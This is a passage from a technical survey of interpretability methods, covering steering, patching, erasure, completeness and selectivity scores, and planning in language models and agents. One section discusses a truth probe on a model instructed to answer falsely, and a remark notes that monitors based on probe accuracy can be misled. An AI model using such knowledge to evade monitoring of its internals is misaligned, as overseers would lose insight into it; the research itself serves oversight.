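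When steering changes behaviour as the decoded content predicts, something along the added vector can influence the network, but the network may not normally rely on that direction. A strong vector can produce activations unlike any that occur on real inputs (off-distribution activations), and the later layers may respond to them in ways that reveal little about how they usually work. Steering with random vectors of the same length helps to detect this, as it did when Bush and colleagues steered the Sokoban agent.

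When steering fails, the vector may have been too weak, or it may have pointed in the direction of the probe's weights when the network reads a different direction. The intervention may also have come after other layers had already used the information, or the network may hold a second copy of it. If two units both carry the goal and later layers use whichever is stronger, reducing either one alone changes nothing, even though the network relies on both.

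### Patching, and a network that counts

In patching, the experimenter copies a whole activation from another run, so there is no need to choose a direction. If the output moves towards that of the other run, the copied activation contains something that differs between the runs and that later layers use. The two inputs should differ as little as possible, so that the experimenter can narrow down what this is. The inputs may be pictures, for example, or rhyming couplets, where researchers patch the activation at the line break. A patch may fail because later layers don't use the patched activation, or because other activations still supply the original information.

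Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probing in a 12-layer transformer that counts objects in pictures. The network cuts each picture into tiles and treats each tile as a token. An additional token, the classification token, gathers information from the tiles, and the network computes its answer from this token. The pictures contained one to ten black shapes, and the network counted all of them correctly.

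Huang and Chang used one picture containing objects A and B and another containing only A. When they copied A's activation from the first picture to the second in the middle layers, the model's count of objects changed from 1 to 2, even though A was in the same place in both pictures. The reverse patch changed the count from 2 to 1. Linear probes could barely read the total count from the object tokens at these layers.

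In the final layers the results were reversed. Probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. Probes could also read the count from the classification token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that a value patched into the classification token in the middle layers does not last because attention is still carrying information to it from the objects.

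The object tokens may contain some information about the count even though probes gave weak results in the middle layers. When Huang and Chang patched the rectangle from a picture with three objects into one that contained only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. The token may represent something like "there are other objects", which would influence the answer without specifying a number from one to ten. A probe for that simpler property might have succeeded. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of pictures in a single network, so the pattern may not be general, but it shows how relying on probe accuracy alone can lead researchers to the wrong layer.

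### Erasing the decoded information

Erasure tests whether the network needs the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property on stored activations.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along the probe's weights: h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too.
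4. Stop when a new probe does hardly any better than always giving the most common answer.
5. Let the network continue from the altered activations and compare its behaviour with the original.

In the robot example, w·h is s and ‖w‖² is 2, so after one round both units equal s/2 + d. Half of the goal signal has moved from unit 1 to unit 2, which had none before. A new probe can still partly read the goal, and the next round removes the one direction that remains. That removes both the goal and the brightness, so a change in behaviour could be due to the loss of either. Subtracting the probe's score along the pattern, which here means from unit 1 only, would have removed only the goal and left d in both units.

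LEACE, a newer erasure method, accounts for such correlations between units. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) cites evidence that LEACE removes part-of-speech information more effectively than INLP and distorts the activations less.

Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT and measured how often it still predicted the correct word. Before erasure, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time, since the word was visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

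| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Correct words after erasure | Correct words after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

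Erasing the part of speech did far more harm than removing random directions, so BERT's final step uses something in the erased directions. Phrase starts were also easy to decode, but erasing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT might still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, because the erasure affects only the computation after it.

Erasing grammatical relations from BERT does general damage, because it removes 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Removing that many directions destroys nearly everything, whichever directions they are. When the word to be predicted was hidden, accuracy was 4.7% both after erasing the relations and after removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations to predict words, but their control provides little support for this.

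Random removal cannot show whether an erasure also removed properties correlated with the target. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network as 32 additional numbers and retrained its last step. Accuracy rose to 97.3% when they restored parts of speech but only to 73.8% when they restored grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed much other information too. The test slightly overstates the recovery, because adding the labels and retraining improves accuracy by three to four points even when nothing has been erased.

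"Amnesic Probing" also found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much BERT relied on it, but six properties are too few to show that none exists. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing, since one clear case is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the network uses the property.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose measuring the intervention itself before drawing conclusions from its effect. An intervention is complete if it fully changes or removes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang defined for probes.)

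Both measures depend on validation probes, which Canby and colleagues train on separate data from the probes that guide the intervention. They compare two sets of probabilities by their total variation distance δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For an intervention that replaces one value with another,

completeness = 1 − δ(P after, P intended).

If the intended goal is "right" and the validation probe gives it a probability of 0.9 afterwards, completeness is 0.9. For an erasure, the intended result is that all k answers are equally likely, and the formula becomes

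completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P after, uniform).

If the probe still gives "left" 0.8 and "right" 0.2, the distance is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. For a property that should stay the same,

selectivity = 1 − δ(P after, P before) / m,

where m is the largest distance possible from the starting probabilities. If the probability that the door is open falls from 0.9 to 0.6, δ is 0.3, m is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.67. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into reliability, their harmonic mean, which is 0.5 for this erasure. Doing nothing is perfectly selective but has a reliability of zero.

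They tested several methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb has to agree with "boy", so the target was the grammatical number of the subject. The property to leave alone was the number of "keys". These are the scores at the last layer:

| Method | Operation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | erases along linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
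| RLACE | erases a small linear subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | moves the activation to the other answer, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | moves it to the other answer, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP, so the difference must come from replacing the value instead of deleting it. Canby and colleagues suggest this is because deletion produces activations that correspond to no possible input. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence, but every English subject has grammatical number. The validation probes were never trained on activations with the number deleted, so the low completeness scores may partly reflect the probes' errors on unfamiliar data.

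AlterRep also had the largest effect on BERT's behaviour, turning almost all of its correct verb forms into wrong ones. In layers 1 to 9, however, the nonlinear methods were more reliable. If this holds for larger models, a linear intervention may fail because it is unsuited to the middle layers, where researchers often look for goals.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that more powerful methods may do more unintended damage, which makes it difficult to attribute a change in behaviour to the target. In later work on this trade-off, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. It reports perfect completeness for its own method and higher reliability than three older methods in nearly every test.

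Even a high completeness score measures only what a probe can read. In the robot example, a validation probe would have the same weights as the original probe, 1 and −1. Setting unit 2 to zero would change the validation probe's output considerably without changing how the robot turns. These scores can reveal a faulty intervention, but researchers still need to measure behaviour.

### Parts of a truth probe

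In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a probe's direction into smaller parts and asked which parts the network uses. The probe uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct at layer 20 to detect whether a statement is true. Although the prompts told the model to answer incorrectly, the probe still separated true from false statements almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98).

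To split up the activations, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each of the 16,384 entries, called features, has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that depends on the input. The probe's score is then approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and again by how much a small change in each feature's strength shifts the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top-16 lists shared only two features, and the top-200 lists shared 22. The researchers then removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation and counted how many answers flipped.

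Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Every answer was still either "True" or "False", so the model had not simply broken down. But the contrast was usually smaller than in the 54-feature result. Across five random samples of the data, removing shared features flipped 10.5% of the answers and removing probe-only features flipped 5.9%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%.

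Further comparisons, most of them with 16 features per set, help to explain the result.

| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features chosen by alignment and strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | not reported |

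Removing the whole direction flipped more answers than removing any of the sets of 16, so the probe reads something the model uses. Ranking by alignment fails partly because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature can point exactly along the probe and contribute nothing if its strength is usually zero. Features selected with strength taken into account affected both the probe and the behaviour more than the other sets did. The evidence shows that a probe's weights alone are not enough to identify which features matter, so the title is too broad.

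The flips lowered the model's accuracy instead of making it honest. In a test with 800 statements, the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. Before the intervention, it answered "True" 710 times and was correct 40% of the time. Removing 16 shared features flipped 86 of the "True" answers and 4 of the 90 "False" ones, and accuracy fell to 33%. The features apparently support the answer "True", whether or not it is correct. The experiment does not identify a decision to deceive, and it covers only one layer of one model.

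### Removing probe directions from a puzzle solver

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports a more negative result for a small network (27 million parameters) that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. The network refines its solution over 16 steps. It updates a low-level state frequently and a high-level state less often, and computes its answer from the high-level state.

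In Sudoku, linear probes on the high-level state identified whether a digit clashed with another in its row, column or box with about 88% accuracy. In mazes, they identified whether the network's current route validly connected the start and the goal with 95.7% accuracy. Rodrigues and Kang found that removing the probe directions had an effect close to zero, as did removing random directions. But setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells from 81.8% to 62.5%.

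They conclude that the probe directions have no special causal role. The experiment supports this for the individual directions, but it does not show that the network ignores the information. Their formula removes only the trained probe's direction, and a new probe could still read the same property from other directions. In the maze network, probes for junctions were 78% accurate on the high-level state, yet probes trained on five different random samples had nearly perpendicular weights, with an average cosine of 0.07. Either the information is available along many directions or the weights are largely noise. Either way, removing one direction is a weak test of whether the network uses the information. The state may also reveal a clash between digits that the network does not need to know about to choose the next digit.

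A sparse autoencoder did not isolate the important information either. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random features.

In the maze experiments, the result also depended heavily on the type of intervention. Setting the low-level state to zero at a single step reduced the share of valid routes by at most 4.5 points, which on its own would suggest that the state hardly matters. Replacing it with the state from a different maze reduced the share by 43 to 56 points at most steps. The network can probably rebuild a zeroed state from the picture of the maze and the high-level state, whereas a state from another maze supplies it with a wrong route.

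### Applying these tests to goals

Grammatical number and object counts are properties of the input, the truth of a statement is a fact about the world, and a clash in a Sudoku grid is a property of a partial solution. None of these targets is an intention, so the percentages are not an estimate of how often a goal probe reads something the network ignores. The Sokoban experiments are more relevant because their target was a plan, and the probe directions influenced behaviour. The arithmetic of filters and patterns still applies to any linear probe, including one for goals, as do the problems of redundancy, unnatural activations and general damage.

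Redundancy may be a worse problem when testing a language model's goals. The instruction usually stays in the prompt, so attention can retrieve it at a later layer or token after an experimenter has erased it from one activation. For a fair test, the experimenter has to intervene at every position from which the model could recover the goal, then use a new probe to check whether the model has recovered it.

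Replacing one goal with another is also safer than deleting a goal, for the reason Canby and colleagues give about grammatical number. The network may never produce activations that correspond to an agent in the middle of a task with no goal. An agent with the other goal is easy to create, and its activations can serve as the replacement and as a standard for comparison.

Replacing a goal leads to more specific predictions than replacing an action. In the grid with an open door and the key and exit on opposite sides, changing the goal from "key" to "exit" should make the agent turn left when the exit is on the left and right when it is on the right. A vector that just encourages left turns would produce the correct move in only half of these layouts. Kwon's steering vector seems to have had a similar fault on one of the Qwen models. The experimenter can also block the new route with a wall.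 If the vector has changed the goal, the agent should look for another way to the exit, and a probe for the state of the door should give the same result as before.

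## Reading planned words in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but some words only fit if the earlier text allows for them. If a sentence is going to end in "accountant", an indefinite article right before it has to be "an". Researchers have asked whether models choose such words in advance or only when they reach them. Future words are also convenient targets for a readout because the model's own output soon provides the labels.

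Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, gave early evidence that a single activation contains information about several of the tokens that follow. They did not call this planning. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for such results, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful later. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and this happens to predict later text too.

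Suppose a model writing a cake recipe has reached "Sift the". It represents the fact that the recipe is for a cake, which helps it choose "flour". The same fact makes "oven" likely twenty tokens later, so a probe could use it to predict "oven". Information like this, which helps with the current word and also happens to predict a later one, is called a breadcrumb. If the model were already working out the baking time, which doesn't help it choose "flour", that would be pre-caching. A probe can succeed in both cases, so its accuracy isn't enough to determine which one occurred.

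### What the definitions of planning demand

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) give the loosest definition of planning. They count a model as planning a paragraph if a readout can recover information about the paragraph before the model writes it. They acknowledge that a powerful readout might infer a plan that isn't there.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. They set two conditions for planning. A representation of a word or concept must cause the model to write that word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning), and also to write a context that suits it (backward planning). After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin"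 later. This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, since the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition but explicitly requires the words in between to make the planned word more likely. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, omit this requirement. They look for a sparse-autoencoder feature that directly promotes a later token. Subtracting this feature must change the next token and at least one other token before the planned one, and must remove the planned token from the output.

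In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui call a place in the network a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe decodes the later word there much better than at other token positions. They call it a "causally active planning site" if patching it redirects the output.

| Definition | A readout recovers the later text | Changing the representation changes the later text | The words in between change too | Those words suit the planned word |
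|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pochinkov and colleagues | required | – | – | – |
| Ma and Rui, active site | – | required | – | – |
| Nainani and colleagues | required | required | required | – |
| Maar and colleagues | – | required | required | required |
| Hanna and Ameisen | – | required | required | required |

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests for planning without any readout. The model gets a list of links that form several equally long branches from one starting point, along with the end point of one branch. It must name the first stop on that branch immediately, without writing any intermediate steps. The branches look alike, so it can only beat chance by tracing the right one internally. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to do this for branches of up to five steps, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with a few examples in its prompt. Models trained on five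 steps could then handle up to eight, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps had failed. The limit therefore seems to come partly from the difficulty of discovering the method, not just of carrying it out.

Whether a result counts as planning can depend on how planning is defined. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict properties of a model's reply from its prompt, such as which character would appear in a story, and took the probes' success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these tests by asking models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a two-layer probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four animals would appear with a macro F1 of 0.6 to 0.7.

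They then replaced that token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they patched, and in most cases the original animal stayed. The probe result would count as evidence of planning on the loosest definition, but the patching result gives little sign that the model used the information the probe read. But the model could still attend to the rest of the prompt, so a plan spread over several tokens might have survived the patch. The generated sentences also gave reason to doubt that the models were planning. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious, so the model had no need to prepare for a fox in particular.

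### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

To find cases that require preparation, Hanna and Ameisen assembled 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Claude 4 Sonnet generated the descriptions, which the researchers filtered by hand and rewrote where necessary. The model under test has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. In a second task, the prompt describes five dogs, four of which went away, and ends with "Now there". The model has to choose "is" or "are" before it writes the number.

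They examined five Qwen3 models with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes in an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few features, in this case drawn from 163,840. The researchers traced how strongly each active feature raised later features and the scores of possible next tokens. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". These features raised others that promote "a" or "an", which in turn raised the score of "an".

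| Parameters | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed | Features for the planned noun when "an" is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | fails | seldom active |
| 4 billion | sometimes | just below chance | far more when the model is right than when it is wrong |
| 8 billion | more often | always | far more when the model is right than when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | over 80% of the time | always | many in both cases |

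The small models wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so they had done the arithmetic by the time they had to write the number but had not used the result to choose the verb. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that simple planning appears somewhere between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Experiments that changed the features support this interpretation. When the researchers set the features for the planned noun to zero, the models chose "an" less reliably. Multiplying those features by five in examples the models had got wrong sharply improved performance on "an", even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features did not help. None of these changes had much effect when the right answer was "a", which is far more common in English and seems to be the default.

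The "accountant" feature might directly raise the score of "an" because the two often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. The change had a much weaker effect than before, so most of the original effect must pass through intermediate features such as those for "a" and "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, without planning ahead. This explanation is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the verb and number belong to a longer and more variable phrase.

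The plan covers only two words, and the mechanism is not general. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", no model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. Few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect.

This kind of planning also doesn't fit neatly into Wu, Morris and Levine's distinction. The model uses its representation of "accountant" to choose the next token, so the representation is not pre-caching. A researcher who looked only for information with no immediate use would miss it.

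### Rabbits, habits and improvised rhymes

Rhyming couplets make longer plans possible. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so a researcher knows roughly where the planned word will appear and how it should sound, but the model can choose any words in between.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed Anthropic model, writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as its ending. They could also make the model end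 the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting a representation of that word.

The intervention meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders cannot inspect.

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The model seems to have improvised the rhyme. No feature met their criteria for a plan at any point in the line, and features promoting "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote that word, when cues about the word's sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab".

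Yet the same model planned in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature was already promoting the "1" needed later in that rule. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Whether a model plans can therefore depend on the task, or even on the token it is about to write.

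### Steering towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues wanted a method that worked on many models without needing a dictionary of features for each one. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme groups, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and used 85 lines from each group to compute steering vectors. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they subtracted the average activation for "-ing" lines from the average for "-ight" lines and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. They applied this method to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

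In one example, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" before steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after. In almost every model, steering at the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. It was clearly less successful in only two models, both among the weakest at rhyming.

This result alone does not show that the models plan. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, so changing the model's record of that word's sound should change the later rhyme even if the model does not use that record until it produces the rhyming word. Evidence of planning has to come from the words between the two that rhyme.

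To test these words, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model complete what remained. If the model had built the line towards an "-ight" rhyme, it should still tend to complete a fragment such as "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with one. In all 23 models, the missing word came from the original rhyme group more often than chance. After steering, it came from the new rhyme group at a similar rate, so the words in between do favour the rhyme.

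However, theme may also explain why they favour it. Many words ending in "-ight" concern darkness, brightness or flying, so an average over lines that end in such words may capture some of these themes as well as the sound. A second line about darkness is more likely to end in "night" whether or not the model planned a rhyme.

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in answers to questions. When they steered a model from "eye" towards "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. This happened in all 23 models, so they conclude that implicit planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen place the threshold higher, partly because they test whether a model plans well enough to get the article right, whereas Maar and colleagues count a small shift in how often it writes "a" and "an" as planning.

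### Looking up the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen also tested couplets, and their account of Qwen3 involves less planning. A larger Qwen3 model shows little sign of a plan when it begins the second line. Near the end of the line, features that detect that a line of poetry is about to end direct attention back to the first line, and the model retrieves the sound it has to match. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens sooner. When the researchers suppressed them, the models that had rhymed successfully did so less than 20% of the time.

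To test for backward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and inserted features for a different sound. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. The middle of the second line also changed more than random variation between attempts would explain.

Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines and asked the steered model to complete them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered words did not make the new rhyme noticeably easier, and the second condition was not met. The largest models showed a slight trend toward meeting it. In a few couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", became active early enough to produce a phrase like "in the night".

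The two tests of the words in between treat the first line differently, which helps explain the disagreement. Maar and colleagues delete the first line, so only the second line can influence the missing word, and even a weak influence becomes visible. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue to steer the model, which gives it a strong clue about the rhyme whatever the rest of the second line contains. Their test could therefore miss a weak effect, but it comes closer to measuring whether the change to the line helps the model reach its new rhyme under the conditions in which it writes.

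### From the rhyme word to the line break

Ma and Rui asked where the information about the rhyme is stored and whether it moves. They took the first lines of 1,200 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had each model they studied write its own second lines. They then trained linear probes to predict the last word of the model's second line from a single activation, choosing among all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. They trained a separate probe for each layer and token position, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing.

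The last word of the couplet came eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, the probes could not beat token frequencies at that distance. In couplets, probes at the line break did far better. They also did better than probes at the first words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme. The information is therefore concentrated at the line break rather than building up steadily as the rhyme approaches.

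This concentration grows with model size. In Gemma-3, the largest difference in accuracy between the line break and the first word of the second line rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, models of up to 8 billion parameters showed no reliable difference, but the largest model in each family showed one.

Ma and Rui next tested whether the models used this information. They took pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "silent doom" and "silent dread", and patched an activation from one run into the other. A successful patch made the model continue the "doom" line with "heard a creaking bed". They used five pairs and drew 20 continuations for each.

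Patching at the line break worked in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. At the best layer, 63% of the continuations used the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). In every other Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3 model tested, the effect was close to zero, and the upper end of the interval never exceeded 21%. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had strong probe signals at the line break but took the rhyme from the last word of the first line at every layer.

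In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word works well in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. By then, the network has copied the rhyme word's sound to the line break, and the tokens of the second line get it from there. Patching the rhyme word at a later layer doesn't change that copy.

Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of this copying. (An attention head is one of the parallel units in an attention module, each with its own pattern of which tokens to read.) At the line break, three of the five direct at least 95% of their attention to the rhyme word. Ma and Rui isolated their contribution in two steps:

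1. They replaced only the activation at the rhyme word and recorded what each head then wrote to the line break.
2. They ran the original prompt again and inserted only the recorded outputs of the five heads.

This produced the new rhyme in 57% of continuations, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the line break. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did heads that mainly read the comma. The 90% figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the location of the copying is well supported. Steering on a larger set of lines also showed the shift around layer 30.

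The copying still does not show that Gemma-3-27B plans a particular word, because it may store only a sound at the line break and choose the word much later. Ma and Rui also measured only the rhyme at the end, not whether the words in between prepared for it. Maar and colleagues partly address this. They also steered Gemma-3-27B at the line break, and their test on incomplete second lines gave results similar to those for steering at the rhyme word. They found the same effect in Gemma2 9B, from a family that Ma and Rui did not test, so Gemma-3-27B is not the only open model that uses the line break.

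The verdict on whether a model plans its couplets therefore depends on the question:

| Test | Qwen3 | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read the coming rhyme especially well at the line break? | yes in the 32-billion model, not reliably up to 8 billion | yes |
| Does patching the rhyme word change the rhyme? | yes, from about 4 billion parameters | yes |
| Does patching the line break change the rhyme? | no | yes |
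| Do the words in between favour the rhyme? | yes for Maar and colleagues, little sign of it for Hanna and Ameisen | yes for Maar and colleagues |

A monitor that relied on probe accuracy would treat Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B as alike, although only one of them uses the information where the probe reads it. Checking for a plan only at the line break would miss the rhyme information that Qwen3 uses.

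### The next paragraph

Outside poetry, researchers rarely know which later word to look for, so over longer spans they try to read out a topic or a summary. Pochinkov and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, at the blank line between two paragraphs, and used two decoders to describe the coming paragraph. One inserts the activations into a fresh copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and generates text from there. The other uses a linear map to convert the activations into the 1,024 numbers that SONAR, a separate network, uses to represent a text. SONAR can then turn those numbers back into text.

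A similarity score measured how close each decoded paragraph was to the real one, with identical texts scoring 1. The fresh copy scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. A model given no information scored 0.20, and one given the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50. By this measure, the activations were about as useful for reconstructing the paragraph as its first five tokens.

The linear map was better at topics, producing a paragraph in at least a related field in 76% of cases, compared with 43% for the fresh copy. But its paragraph shared moderately specific details with the original in only 3% of cases, compared with 15% for the fresh copy. Decoding an outline of the whole reply from the end of the prompt worked less well. The topic match was moderate or better for 54% of texts, and few details matched.

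Much of the success with topics may not involve looking ahead. The third paragraph of an article on bees is usually about bees, and the prompts in this study listed the topics to cover. The comparison includes no input baseline given the earlier text.

A second experiment partly answers this objection. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture, and applied the fresh-copy decoder token by token. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 just after. The decoder was therefore recovering more than the document's general subject. The jump also suggests that the model prepares each paragraph only on reaching it, though it may have represented the second topic earlier in a form that this decoder could not use.

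### The next event in a story

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, included the missing baseline. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 long stories each. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then marked 23,355 events in the stories and labelled each as changing a character's inner state, a relationship between characters, the outside world, or more than one of these. Human readers checked the events in 30 stories and, by majority vote, accepted 91.9% of them.

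Jung and colleagues used linear probes at the end of each event to predict the labels of the events that followed. They measured success by average precision, which is 1 if the probe ranks every event that has a label above every event that lacks it. A probe that gives every event the same score has an average precision equal to the share of events with that label. For the next event, the probes beat this baseline by 0.19 to 0.28, depending on the model, and they still beat it at least four events ahead.

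This can happen even if the model has not planned anything about the fourth event, because a story full of quarrels will probably contain more quarrels. Jung and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a separate Google model's embeddings of the text so far. For the next event, the activations were better by 0.04 to 0.09. From the second event onwards, no model's activations reliably beat both of the main text baselines.

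The evidence that activations add information beyond the text is limited to the next event. But the baseline is demanding, because an embedding model trained on large amounts of text may itself have learned what usually happens next in stories. The storytelling model may therefore have information about later events even if a probe on its activations predicts them no better than a probe on the text.

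Steering gave different results in the two models Jung and colleagues tried. In OLMo-3.1-32B, they took a vector from the probe for relationship events and added it at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the story. At a moderately high strength, this raised the average share of such events by 17 percentage points, and the opposite vector lowered it by 24. At double that strength, the shifts were larger, but 7 of 100 stories pushed towards relationship events contained no events. Probes had predicted event types best in Gemma-4-31B, but at higher strengths both vectors lowered the share of relationship events and much of the text broke down.

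Even the success in OLMo does not show that the model normally uses the decoded information to choose its next event, because the vector acted on every token and may have made the whole story more sociable from the start. A more direct test would be to patch the activations at the end of a single event, as Ma and Rui did at the end of a line.

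## Reading goals, preferences and action sequences in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model whose output includes actions, such as a move in a maze or a web search, and whose next prompt contains the results. Its actions have consequences outside the text, so researchers can compare a decoded goal or plan with what the agent then does and with the best actions it could have taken. In a small maze, they can make this comparison exactly.

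### A maze written as text

Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate square grids with sides of 7 to 15 cells, ranging from open rooms to mazes without loops. The prompt contains the whole grid, with one token per cell: A for the agent, G for the goal, # for a wall and an underscore for open floor. It also contains an instruction to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model writes some brief reasoning, outputs one move and then receives the updated grid.

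Since the prompt shows the whole grid, A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, can find the optimal moves. The agent's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. An agent that tries to reach G with limited skill would behave like this, but the results don't explain the agent's mistakes. It might misjudge where things are, or it might not pursue G consistently.

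### The decoded map

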